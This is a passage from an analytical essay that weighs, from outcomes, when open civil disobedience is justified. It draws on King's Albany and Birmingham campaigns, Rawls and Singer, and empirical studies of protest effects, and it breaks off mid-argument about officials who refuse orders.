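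The leaders obeyed the order as narrowly as they could. They said it applied to them and the people working directly with them, and that they had no responsibility to discourage anyone else from protesting. On the evening of July 21, 161 people marched on City Hall, and the police arrested them.

On July 24 appeals judge Elbert Tuttle dissolved the order because Elliott had no jurisdiction to issue it. Obeying it had delayed the leaders by about four days. That day King, Anderson and King (1962) wrote in a telegram, *To Albany City Commission and Asa D. Kelley*, that they did not consider this a victory, and begged the city to talk to them. That night officers beat a pregnant woman during a march, by King's account, and onlookers threw bottles and stones. King suspended mass demonstrations and declared a day of penance. The police arrested him again on July 27 at a prayer vigil. He left jail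 on August 10 and agreed to halt the protests, though the city had not committed to desegregate.

The movement's lawyers continued their case, and in 1964 Elliott himself ordered the city to stop enforcing segregation in public facilities and to stop interfering with protests. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act that same year, so it is hard to know what the lawsuit would have achieved alone. The outcome of the protests is also disputed. Walker (1963), in a letter from King's organization, rejected the claim that the city had "effectively broken" the demonstrations, arguing that Albany's Black residents had neither accepted segregation nor given up on peaceful protest.

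### Birmingham, April 1963

The next big campaign was in Birmingham, Alabama. King says in *The Birmingham Campaign* that the organizers thought they had scattered their efforts too widely in Albany, so this time they concentrated on downtown merchants, who could not make a profit without Black customers. They planned a boycott for the Easter shopping season and postponed it twice to keep it out of a mayoral election. The sit-ins began on April 3.

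A Birmingham ordinance required a permit for marches. According to testimony quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), when a woman asked the police commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, for a permit, he told her he would "picket you over to the City Jail." On April 10, 1963, at the city's request, a state judge ordered 139 people and two organizations not to march without a permit. The judge did not hear from any of them first.

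King and his colleagues announced the next day that they would disobey the court order. They said they had respected federal orders because federal courts had repeatedly upheld civil rights. Alabama's officials were openly defying the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools, and were now using the state courts to preserve segregation. On April 12, Good Friday, King led about fifty people toward downtown, and the police arrested them all. He wrote that his movement had never disobeyed a court order before.

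King marched in Birmingham without knowing whether it would succeed. The night before the march, the bondsman who had been providing bail told the organizers he could not continue. About 300 protesters were still in jail, and King was the person best able to raise money for their release. One adviser told him that if he went to jail, "The battle of Birmingham is lost." But King had encouraged hundreds of others to go to jail, and he wondered what people would think of a leader who then excused himself. He told his advisers that he didn't know what would happen or where the money would come from, and called his decision a "faith act."

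A consequentialist need not think King's decision reckless. He was weighing its effects on the bail fund and on the movement's morale, and he had no good way to measure either. Within days, the singer Harry Belafonte raised $50,000 for bail.

Levine notes that the campaign ended in a deal, and that a bomb at the Sixteenth Street Baptist Church killed four girls in September. Socialist Worker's *King, nonviolence and the Albany Movement* argues that Connor's brutality toward the protesters finally forced the Kennedy administration to back a new civil rights law. It also says that King's aide Wyatt Walker planned a showdown with Connor, expecting police violence to bring more of Black Birmingham into the movement.

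Critics at the time complained that the protests, even if peaceful, caused violence. King replied that this was like condemning a robbed man because his money had led to the robbery. He was right about who was guilty. But people with money don't usually count on being robbed, whereas Walker was counting on Connor to respond with violence. The injuries Walker expected belong in S, and the public outrage belongs in B. It also matters who got hurt, because the marchers had volunteered and promised not to hit back, while people who merely lived nearby had agreed to nothing. But obedience had not kept people safe either. Between 1957 and January 1963, Birmingham had seen seventeen unsolved bombings of Black churches and civil rights leaders' homes.

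The Albany and Birmingham campaigns differed in too many other ways to show that obedience caused the failure in Albany or that defiance caused the success in Birmingham. Albany's police chief, Laurie Pritchett, told his men to avoid violence, while Connor did the same in Birmingham for a while but soon brought out police dogs. The Birmingham organizers also had a narrower target, an effective boycott and the lessons of Albany. The Albany leaders obeyed Elliott's order for only a few days, during which 161 other people marched anyway, and the leaders were free to march for more than two weeks before they agreed to stop. King had also broken Albany's parade rules in December, so the campaign there was not a clear test of obedience. Nor can we know what would have happened in Birmingham if King had not marched on Good Friday.

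The cases show that the same person can reasonably give different answers. In Albany, King had a sympathetic appeals court that could act within days, and much federal goodwill to lose. In Birmingham, he expected the courts to obstruct him.

### "Wait"

In January 1963, eight white Alabama clergymen urged people to pursue racial disputes in the courts and to obey the courts' decisions peacefully in the meantime. In *A Letter from Eight Alabama Clergymen to Martin Luther King Jr* (1963), a pamphlet that also contains King's reply, they reported some signs since then of "increased forbearance and a willingness to face facts." If they were right, repeal was getting closer and defiance was harder to justify.

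King (1963) answered from his cell, in *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*, that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". His best evidence came from Birmingham itself, where merchants had promised the previous September to take down their humiliating racial signs, and the local movement had suspended its demonstrations in return. A few signs came down and then went back up. The new mayor, Albert Boutwell, was gentler than Connor but still a segregationist, and King saw no reason to think he would act without pressure.

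King also rejected the idea that time would cure injustice by itself. He thought that time was neutral, and that opponents of civil rights had used it better than supporters had. In the example, T may therefore stay at 6 indefinitely if the campaigners only wait, rather than falling by one each year. But King did not dismiss legal work. He wrote that the movement had never made a gain "without determined legal and nonviolent pressure", and the Albany appeal was an example of legal pressure.

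King's most painful passage, about the people who have to wait, describes him trying to explain to his six-year-old daughter why she couldn't go to the amusement park she had seen on television. The total harm is the same whoever suffers it, but the people adding it up may leave some out. Suppose a white moderate counts all the disorder that protests cause but only a fifth of the harm that segregation does. He thinks the law does 20 units of harm a year instead of 100, and won't support defiance unless it has an 83% chance of success. If he counts less than 15% of the harm, he will oppose defiance even if it is certain to work. He may sincerely agree with the protesters' goal, as King said such people constantly did, and still always think it is too soon to act.

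Some consequentialists instead give extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off. If they count the law's harm double, the tipping point falls from 43% to 38%. However much weight they give that harm, the tipping point cannot fall below a third, because the same victims suffer the two extra years if defiance fails. This is a reason to listen to the victims about whether to take the risk. A visiting activist who can go home afterward may give too little weight to those two years, just as the moderate gives too little to the first six.

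King also warned that if white Americans dismissed nonviolent defiance, millions of Black Americans would turn to nationalist groups out of despair, and the result would be a "frightening racial nightmare." This risk adds to the expected harm of waiting. If six years of obedience carry a 20% risk of violence that would do 300 units of harm, and defiance removes that risk, the tipping point falls to 33%.

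Much of the letter argues from moral principle rather than outcomes. King held that people have a moral responsibility to disobey unjust laws, and he judged laws partly by whether they fit a higher moral law. He also wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and lovingly, and accept the penalty.

### The price of the Birmingham march

King and seven other ministers each got five days in jail and a $50 fine for contempt of court. In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, accepted that the parade ordinance and the order raised serious constitutional questions. But he held that the ministers should have taken those questions to the Alabama courts before they marched, because "no man can be judge in his own case."

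An earlier case shows why this rule is useful. When a federal court ordered a high school in Clinton, Tennessee, to admit Black students, John Kasper came to organize a campaign to drive them out. The court ordered him to stop interfering. He told a crowd that the order didn't mean anything, and an appeals court upheld his conviction for contempt. If people were free to ignore any order they sincerely believed to be invalid, Kasper could have ignored this one.

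King had already faced this problem on the witness stand in Albany (King, 1962, *Testimony in Asa D. Kelly et al., v. M. S. Page et al*). The city's lawyer asked whether people who disagreed with the Supreme Court might violate its decisions too. King said they could, if they did it openly and without violence and accepted the penalty. These conditions would discourage people who care little about their cause, but they wouldn't stop people who care a great deal and are wrong, such as the segregationists who were willing to go to jail.

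The rule also lets a city block a protest tied to a particular date, as Chief Justice Earl Warren stressed in his dissent. A city can get an order without a hearing two days before a Good Friday march, and the day will have passed by the time a higher court lifts the order. Warren pointed out that Birmingham would never have asked for the order if it had meant to give the ministers a permit. The ministers went to court afterward to challenge the order and the ordinance rather than evade the law. People often test a statute this way, by breaking it and then arguing at their trial that it is unconstitutional.

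Both opinions can be partly right, as the manager and the nurse were about the patient with one usable vein. A judge choosing one rule for both King and Kasper has a strong case for "obey the order until a court lifts it." King had to decide only about his own march, which was well worth five days in jail.

He might have lost even less. Stewart wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the ministers had first challenged the order and met with delay. They had two days, and a lawyer could have prepared a motion to dissolve it in a few hours, though the Alabama courts might not have granted it. *Walker v. Birmingham*, an encyclopedia article on the case, notes that the Supreme Court held the ordinance unconstitutional in 1969, six years after the march.

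### Rawls's conditions

John Rawls's conditions for justified civil disobedience serve much the same purpose as a comparison of outcomes, although he was not a consequentialist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. He was writing about nearly just societies, where he thought people normally have a duty to obey the law. He required protesters to target a serious and long-standing injustice, to use disobedience only as a last resort, and to coordinate with other minorities who have similar complaints.

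The requirement of serious injustice rules out cases with too little to gain. If a law does only 20 units of harm a year, and defiance still causes 60 units, the chance of success has to be more than 83%. Rawls also wanted the injustice to be clear by principles that most people already accept, because the majority is then more likely to give way. He thought racial segregation met this standard but economic inequality did not.

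Critics object that this excludes people who are ahead of their time, such as campaigners for animals. An outcome-based version of the condition can allow for their defiance. Defiance in an unpopular cause is unlikely to succeed, but repeal by ordinary means may also take longest. If repeal would take 30 years, a 9% chance of success is enough to meet the condition.

Trying legal methods first makes sense when they are quick and have some prospect of working. Suppose defiance has a 50% chance of success, so that its expected harm is 560 units. Six months of talks would add 50 units of harm while the law stays in force, so they are worth trying first if they have more than about a 9% chance of ending it. After one broken promise, the chance may well be lower. Requiring defiance to be a "last resort" could delay it indefinitely, because people can always write another petition. Rawls argued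 that people may stop trying legal methods once past attempts have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic, and by that standard King had waited long enough.

Coordination matters because the public can pay attention to only so many protests. Suppose two groups would each have a 50% chance of success alone but only 30% if they protest in the same month, and that protesting is better than obeying at 50% but worse at 30%. It would then be better for them to take turns. But a group facing an emergency can't wait for its turn, and it seems unfair to make one minority wait because another refuses to cooperate.

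### Asking a majority to think again

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, described civil disobedience in 1973 as "a plea for reconsideration." He thought protesters may break the law to make a majority look again at its decision, but should not try to make the decision so burdensome that the majority has to reverse it. Singer saw a democratic vote as a fair compromise between people who disagree. Protesters can accept that compromise and still ask for another hearing, but they claim more than an equal share of power if they force the result.

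A simpler argument from outcomes is that persuasion should work better for good causes than for bad ones, while coercion, such as blocking a road, works regardless of the cause. Suppose there are ten campaigns, half of them for good causes, and a victory is worth 100 units if the cause is good and −100 if it is bad. If persuasion wins half the good campaigns and a tenth of the bad ones, the expected total is 250 − 50 = 200. If coercion wins 60% of both, the expected total is zero. Protesters on either side who are sure their cause is good will still prefer coercion's 60% chance of winning to persuasion's 50%.

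This argument assumes that the majority would listen to a good case, and that it really is a majority. King pointed out that in some Alabama counties where most people were Black, not one Black person was registered to vote. The white legislature's decisions were therefore not a compromise with the people it had excluded. After the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, King concluded that appeals to conscience needed the support of "some form of constructive coercive power."

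He had that power in Birmingham. A few days before Easter, the organizers counted fewer than twenty Black customers in all the downtown stores. This gave the merchants a reason to negotiate even if their views on segregation hadn't changed. Much of the pressure came from people who broke no law by shopping elsewhere or not at all, so whether a protest is coercive is a separate question from whether it is illegal.

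King's stated aim falls somewhere between persuasion and coercion. He wanted a crisis that would "inevitably open the door to negotiation," which forces the other side to talk but leaves open what it will agree to. This compromise is attractive to a consequentialist because a bad cause may still lose in the negotiations. But the more the merchants need the money, the less freedom they have to refuse.

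### When disobedience is not civil

Delmas thinks that philosophers have defined acceptable protest too narrowly. She notes that few acts of disobedience fit Rawls's definition, and that Thoreau, Gandhi and King didn't really fit it either. She defends some disobedience that is covert, evasive, offensive or even violent, and cites the English suffragists who smashed shop windows and a French farmer accused of helping migrants cross the border from Italy. She argues from duties of justice, fairness, rescue and political membership, not from total outcomes.

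A consequentialist can reach the same conclusion about covert help more directly. If smugglers spare a law's victims 30 units of harm a year for the six years until repeal, and the arrests cause 60 units of harm, the smugglers do 120 units of net good without persuading anyone. Meanwhile, other people can obey the law and campaign against it. Giving the police advance notice, as Rawls asked of civil disobedients, would defeat the smugglers' purpose.

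Violence is harder to defend by its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the public is more likely to turn against protests it regards as violent, and the authorities are more likely to crush them. Karuna Mantena argues that Gandhi and King chose nonviolence largely because they thought violence would not work. Damaging property is different from injuring people, and some philosophers treat it as a separate category. But suffragists who broke windows still had to ask whether doing so would bring the vote closer, and historians can disagree about that too.

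Delmas also complains that philosophers usually ask whether disobedience is permissible and hardly ever whether it is a duty. Act consequentialists do consider it a duty when it would produce the best outcome, but that duty can require great sacrifice. Jim Peck, a Freedom Rider, needed 53 stitches for his head wounds alone and nearly died on the way to a hospital that would treat him.

When a journalist asked another white Freedom Rider why he felt responsible for taking part, he said he thought it was every American's responsibility. But getting on the bus can't have been every American's responsibility, because someone who was likely to punch a Klansman back would have done the campaign more good by staying in New York and raising bail.

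## What does the evidence say about whether open defiance works?

Someone deciding whether to join a sit-in needs to estimate the chance that it will work. In the example of the law that would last six years if campaigners obeyed it, defiance was better only if its chance of success was above 43%, but the example doesn't show how to tell whether that chance is 30% or 60%. The ideal way to find out would be to randomly assign half of several hundred campaigns against similar laws to break the law and the rest to use only lawful pressure, then record how long each law lasted.

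Nobody can run that experiment, so most researchers have compared nonviolent campaigns with violent ones, or protest with no protest at all, and many have measured opinions or votes instead of whether a law was repealed. These comparisons can mislead because nonviolent protest includes legal acts, such as a march with a permit, as well as illegal ones, such as a sit-in that ends in arrests. Martin (2022), in *Towards strategic rioting?*, even questions whether peaceful demonstrations in the United States count as nonviolent action, a term that he and other theorists use for methods outside routine politics.

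### German climate protests

Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, came close to comparing lawful and unlawful protest for the same cause. They used a German survey that interviews people year-round, and compared answers from the two weeks before a protest with other people's answers from the two weeks after it. Whether someone is interviewed just before or just after a protest is largely chance, so a difference in the answers is probably due to the protest. The data covered 17 protests between 2016 and 2020 and 24,535 observations.

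The share of people concerned about climate change rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points after a protest. It was already 81% in 2015. The rise was 0.98 points after strikes by Fridays for Future, the youth movement, and 1.62 points after protests by Ende Gelände and Extinction Rebellion, which blocked coal mines and roads. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Brehm and Gruhl sorted the protests by who organized them, so their comparison doesn't quite separate lawful from unlawful protest. Four of the thirteen events they called confrontational were demonstrations or a protest camp, while pupils who left school to join a strike were often breaking attendance rules.

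Still, the results count against the common claim that civil disobedience turns the public against its cause. Brehm and Gruhl found no statistically significant drop in concern in any group, and concern among right-leaning respondents rose by 3 points. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics helpful or harmful* describes a British study which found that Extinction Rebellion's disruption in 2019 strengthened environmental attitudes.

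Protests had less effect when more people were already concerned. For every ten points of existing concern, the gain shrank by about 1.4 points. A campaign about an injustice few people have thought about may therefore change more minds than a campaign about a famous one, if it can get people's attention.

### Attention and unpopularity

Brehm and Gruhl studied only protests that had made the evening news, and disruptive protests make the news more easily. In April 2023 an Extinction Rebellion march in London drew at least a hundred times as many people as the largest protest by Just Stop Oil, a small British group that blocked traffic and interrupted sports events. Just Stop Oil still got more newspaper coverage that month, according to the article counts in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026).

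Most coverage of Just Stop Oil was about the disruption it caused. The group wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, but only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licenses. In July 2023, Berglund and colleagues surveyed a non-representative sample of 250 people. Of these, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say fairly accurately what it wanted.

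Just Stop Oil may still have put licensing on the agenda. The number of articles about oil and gas licenses rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after a surge in articles about the group. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licenses than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. By February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security caused the drop in support, since few people knew that the ban was Just Stop Oil's demand. Concern about climate change hardly changed. They conclude that, in terms of public opinion, the group was "neither effective nor counterproductive."

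In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won the ban. The Labour Party had adopted that policy, but Berglund and colleagues say no one can know whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

The harms are easier to see. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison. Politicians also used the group to justify tougher protest laws, although many people had wanted such laws before it existed. When Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023 how courts should punish nonviolent but disruptive protest, only 29% of people chose prison. But in a 2024 survey about sentences for Just Stop Oil's activists, a majority welcomed the harsh ones. An unpopular group may make it easier for a government to punish the group's members, and perhaps other protesters too, and that harm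 belongs in S.

Experiments help explain the unpopularity. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments with a total of 3,399 participants. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalized property than when they protested more mildly. This held for movements on the left and the right, including animal rights and anti-abortion groups. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral and so identified less with the protesters. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself.

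In these experiments, "extreme" meant harmful or highly disruptive, not illegal. Openly refusing to pay a tax, as Thoreau did, is illegal but doesn't delay anyone's journey to work, and a strike can disrupt a whole city even when it is lawful. The results are therefore more useful for deciding whether to cause disruption, such as by blocking a road, than for deciding whether to break the law.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether open defiance also reduces support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 British adults. Reading about activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property, rather than holding a peaceful rally, made people think worse of the activists but didn't reduce support for climate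 action. By contrast, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that support for climate policies fell as well.

Whether open defiance works may depend on which policy researchers ask about. In a Danish experiment by Clara Vandeweerdt, people who read a news article about activists blocking a road to protest the construction of new motorways became more favorable to new motorways. But the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) reports that across this experiment and a British one, people who read about a disruptive protest were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue than people who had read nothing. Their general concern about it didn't change. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that reading about recent British protests increased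 support for climate policies but made people somewhat less likely to see themselves as environmentalists.

It matters how the campaigners expect to win. If parliament has ignored a problem for years, getting people to talk about it may be worth irritating some of them. If voters are about to decide on the motorway itself, blocking a road could lose the vote. It also matters whom the campaigners need to persuade, because some experiments suggest that nonviolent rule-breaking works better than lawful protest on people who resist a cause, provided they don't see the protesters as hostile.

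### When a radical group helps a moderate one

A group that makes itself unpopular can still help its allies. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, people read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood. Some of the radical activists also advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

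In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 but raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, which was about climate groups and used a different scale, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2. People saw the moderates as less radical by comparison. Radical demands did not have the same effect on support.

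In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. This could still benefit the movement overall if the moderate group is the one that negotiates with ministers and drafts bills, but it does more harm than good if the radicals need the public to join them.

Simpson and colleagues note that reading about two groups one after the other may exaggerate the contrast between them. Ozden and Ostarek (2023), in *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, describe a test with a real campaign, in which the polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample before and after Just Stop Oil's week-long blockade of the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends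 of the Earth. These results fit the theory, but the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate conference was in the news at the same time.

Radical groups can strengthen or weaken moderate ones and seldom leave them unaffected, according to a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarized in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*. Many studies found a benefit, but harm was more likely when the radicals used violence. A campaigner who can't keep her own side peaceful should therefore be cautious about counting this benefit toward B.

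### Votes after the protests of the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected news coverage, public opinion and voting. In presidential elections, counties near nonviolent protests shifted 1.6 to 2.5% toward the Democrats, then the party of civil rights. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect.

Wasow estimated that the riots in many cities after Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination in April 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency that November. Places with riots differed from places without them in many other ways, so Wasow compared wetter places with drier ones, because people are less likely to riot in the rain. If April rain affected the November vote only by preventing riots, this comparison is a little like assigning riots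 at random.

Wasow's findings are good evidence against rioting in 1968 but weaker evidence for breaking the law peacefully. The nonviolent protests he studied included lawful marches as well as sit-ins, so his estimate doesn't show which did more good. Peaceful protesters also gained most from news coverage when police or vigilantes attacked them. Anyone planning a campaign that relies on such attacks has to count the injuries in S, and the campaign may get little coverage if the police chief tells his men to stay calm, as happened in Albany.

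The civil rights protests could change public priorities quickly. In December 1962 about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem, and by the middle of 1963, after the Birmingham campaign, 48% did. The figure then fell almost as fast. The pressure that defiance puts on legislators may last only a few months, so it helps if reformers have a bill ready.

Not every study of riots found a backlash. Wasow cites research by Ryan Enos and colleagues showing that violent protest in Los Angeles increased voters' support for some education spending. Enos, quoted by Blei, also warns against applying the lessons of the 1960s to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots then were far more destructive than recent ones.

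### Campaigns to bring down governments

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argued that more people are willing to join a nonviolent campaign, and that a large and varied movement is more likely to win over soldiers, officials and business owners.

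The evidence for this claim now looks much weaker. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalyzed the data and found that the book misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable adjustments to the statistics. They conclude that the data provide "no clear basis" for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though not that nonviolence backfires.

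Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, found that nonviolence made no statistically significant difference in three of the book's eight main models. The book marked those three results as significant, but the markers referred to a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants. Dworschak then added one failed nonviolent campaign to the 134 campaigns in the most detailed model that did show an advantage. In most of his simulations, this made the advantage statistically insignificant. One more failure barely changes the overall success rates, so the result must already have been fragile.

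Chenoweth and Stephan probably missed some failed nonviolent campaigns, because a peaceful movement that collapses after two months may leave little record, while historians write about civil wars whoever wins. Fabrice Lehoucq, whose work Dworschak discusses, found 13 South American campaigns that he thought belonged in the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth acknowledged that some cases were missing but replied that Lehoucq may have used different inclusion criteria.

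Another of Dworschak's tests is more favorable to the book. His model compares campaigns of similar size, which hides part of nonviolence's benefit if it works by attracting more people. When he stopped adjusting for size, nonviolence's advantage grew and was less affected by adding missing failures, although an unmeasured factor could still explain it.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, gives updated figures for 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019.

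| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

"Success" here means the campaign brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak. By that definition, a movement that wins the vote ten years after its largest march counts as a failure.

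The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s and then fell. Chenoweth thinks this is mainly because campaigns have changed. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% after 2010, and the share of campaigns with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half. Chenoweth also thinks recent movements have relied too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes and mass civil disobedience. This is some reason to think that refusing to cooperate works better than marching, but Chenoweth is interpreting the trend rather than testing that claim.

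Democracy movements may fare even worse. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* says that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010. They are also dangerous to join. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006.

None of these figures estimates the chance that a sit-in will change a law in a democracy. A sit-in's aim is more modest than a revolution's, so it should be easier to achieve. But organizers are usually choosing between a sit-in and a lawsuit, and the finding that nonviolence works better than civil war doesn't help them choose.

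### How well does lawful reform work?

People who advise campaigners to use lawful means rarely say how often those means succeed. That rate would be hard to measure, because a full count would have to include every petition officials ignored and every bill that died in committee. Chenoweth notes that thousands of campaigns since 1900 have sought goals such as labor rights and women's rights, but that figures are much easier to find for campaigns against governments.

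Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, quoted by Wasow, found in 2014 that average citizens and mass-based interest groups have "little or no independent influence" on American government policy. Wasow also cites political scientists who think such groups can represent people effectively. If Gilens and Page are right, writing to a member of Congress may achieve little, though that doesn't mean a sit-in would achieve more.

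Lawsuits can be slow even when they succeed. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that the ruling did very little by itself. Ten years after the ruling, nearly all Black children in the South still attended segregated schools. Desegregation sped up only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the federal government could withhold money from districts that refused to desegregate. Rosenberg concluded that courts can seldom produce major social change unless other parts of government help them.

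Anyone in 1954 who expected a court victory to end school segregation soon would have badly underestimated T, the time the unjust law would last if campaigners obeyed it. But Rosenberg argues against relying on courts alone, not against all lawful reform, since the Civil Rights Act was an ordinary law.

Michael McCann and other critics reply that Rosenberg looked mainly for direct effects. A lawsuit can also persuade people that they have rights worth fighting for and give them a reason to organize, or help a protest already under way. The Montgomery bus boycott lasted more than a year and ended after the Supreme Court struck down segregation on the city's buses.

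The legal historian Michael Klarman argued that the *Brown* ruling enraged white Southerners and helped extreme segregationists win office, and that their violence against protesters then turned the rest of the country against segregation. If he is right, a legal victory can also cause a backlash, so campaigners who count the backlash against sit-ins should also count the backlash against lawsuits.

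### Why success rates mislead

Movements choose their tactics partly according to their chances, which can make a tactic look better than it is. Suppose tactics make no difference to the outcomes of 100 campaigns. Fifty face a weak government and have a 60% chance of winning, and fifty face a strong one and have a 20% chance. Forty of the first fifty choose nonviolence, but only ten of the second fifty do. The nonviolent campaigns would then be expected to win 24 + 2 = 26 times out of 50, or 52%, and the violent ones 6 + 8 = 14 times out of 50, or 28%. This gap is close to the one Chenoweth and Stephan found, even though tactics had no effect in this example.

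Researchers try to correct for this by comparing campaigns in similar conditions, but they can't measure everything the organizers knew. The bias can also make defiance look less effective than it is. If people break the law only after every lawful method has failed, defiance is tried only in the hardest cases. Simpson and colleagues describe another possibility, in which a radical group escalates because a moderate rival is already gaining support. An observer might then credit the radicals with support the moderates were already gaining.

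People also remember victories better than defeats. If 40 of 100 campaigns succeed, and history books include all the successes but only half the failures, readers will find 40 successes among 70 campaigns and think that 57% succeed. The same bias affects lawful reform, since people remember *Brown* and forget most of the lawsuits that lost.

Separating the effects of groups that work at the same time is even harder. Twice in the German data, a climate strike and an Ende Gelände protest happened within three days of each other, and Brehm and Gruhl had to count each pair as one protest. The civil rights movement used lawsuits, boycotts, lobbying and sit-ins in the same years, often in the same cities.

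Some of these methods may have worked only in combination. If Congress would not have passed the Civil Rights Act without both the lobbying and the sit-ins, each made the whole difference, just as each of the three people who crossed the grass together did all of the damage. A campaigner in that position needs to know what another sit-in would add to the lobbying already going on, which a table of success rates doesn't show. She doesn't need to divide the credit between the two.

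### Estimating the chance of success

She shouldn't use the best-known figure, 51%, as her estimate by default, because it describes campaigns with different aims and the rate was lower in the last decade for which Chenoweth gives figures. According to *Do protests work?*, a critical review of research on protest, the main claims of a widely read report by the advocacy group Social Change Lab are well supported, but the report overstates the strength of some of the evidence. She can reasonably believe that protest can influence opinion and be much less sure that illegal protest does so better than legal protest.

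The measured effects are usually a few percentage points, which matter most when the outcome is close. Suppose a referendum will repeal the law if more than half of voters support repeal. The campaign expects 48%, and its forecast follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, so it has about a 25% chance of winning. If defiance adds 1.6 points, the chance rises to about 45%. If the campaign expects only 35%, the same gain leaves it with almost no chance. Brehm and Gruhl measured extra concern about an issue, which won't turn into votes one for one, so the first calculation overstates the benefit of defiance.

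She can learn more from the details of her own case. She should raise her estimate of success if many people will take part and can stay peaceful, if the public has not heard much about the injustice, and if a moderate group is ready to negotiate. It also helps if the protest makes its demand obvious. Anyone could see what Black students wanted when they sat down at a segregated lunch counter, but few people could tell from a disrupted tennis match that the protesters wanted a ban on new oil licenses. She should lower her estimate if winning depends on voters approving a measure that the protest would make unpopular.

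She may end up putting the chance somewhere between 15% and 45%, and even a range that wide can guide her decision. In the repeal-time example, expected harm depends only on the average of her estimates, which is 30% if she thinks every value in the range equally likely. If lawful reform would take 6 years, 30% is below the 43% she needs, so she should obey and keep campaigning. If it would take 20 years, she needs only 13%, so even 15% is high enough. Finding out how long similar reforms have taken, including the years before officials enforced them, may help her more than another study of protest.

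She can also test her estimate on a small scale. Before asking hundreds of people to risk jail, the organizers could hold a small sit-in at one store and see how the police, the newspapers and the customers react. The test may cause arrests or a backlash, or get too little attention to show what a large protest would do. But if the store's owner offers to negotiate after two days, they will have learned something they couldn't have learned by counting past revolutions.

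## Does the answer change for officials, soldiers and employees?

A police officer ordered to arrest students at a segregated lunch counter might have thought the segregation law unjust. He could refuse, but another officer would probably make the arrest, and might be rougher about it. Refusing could also leave his partner without help. But he could resign, whereas a citizen's closest equivalent is to leave the country, which is much harder.

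People rely on office-holders more than on strangers, so an official's disobedience tends to have larger side effects. If one taxpayer refuses to pay, the treasury can still pay its bills. If the only official who can authorize pensions refuses to sign anything until parliament repeals an unjust law, 50,000 pensioners go unpaid. The same dependence gives an official unusual power to do good. If she instead refuses to sign an order evicting those pensioners, they keep their homes until the government finds someone else who can sign it.

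### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

People often excuse obedience by saying that someone else would carry out the order anyway, and this can be true. When it is, refusing prevents little harm, so G, the shortfall, is smaller than it looks.

Let R be the harm the agent expects if she leaves and a successor takes over, and A the harm she will do herself if she stays. Staying also has costs, C. They include the good she could have done in another job or by resigning in protest, the respectability she lends to her employer, and the damage to her own judgment. Staying is better when

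R − A > C.

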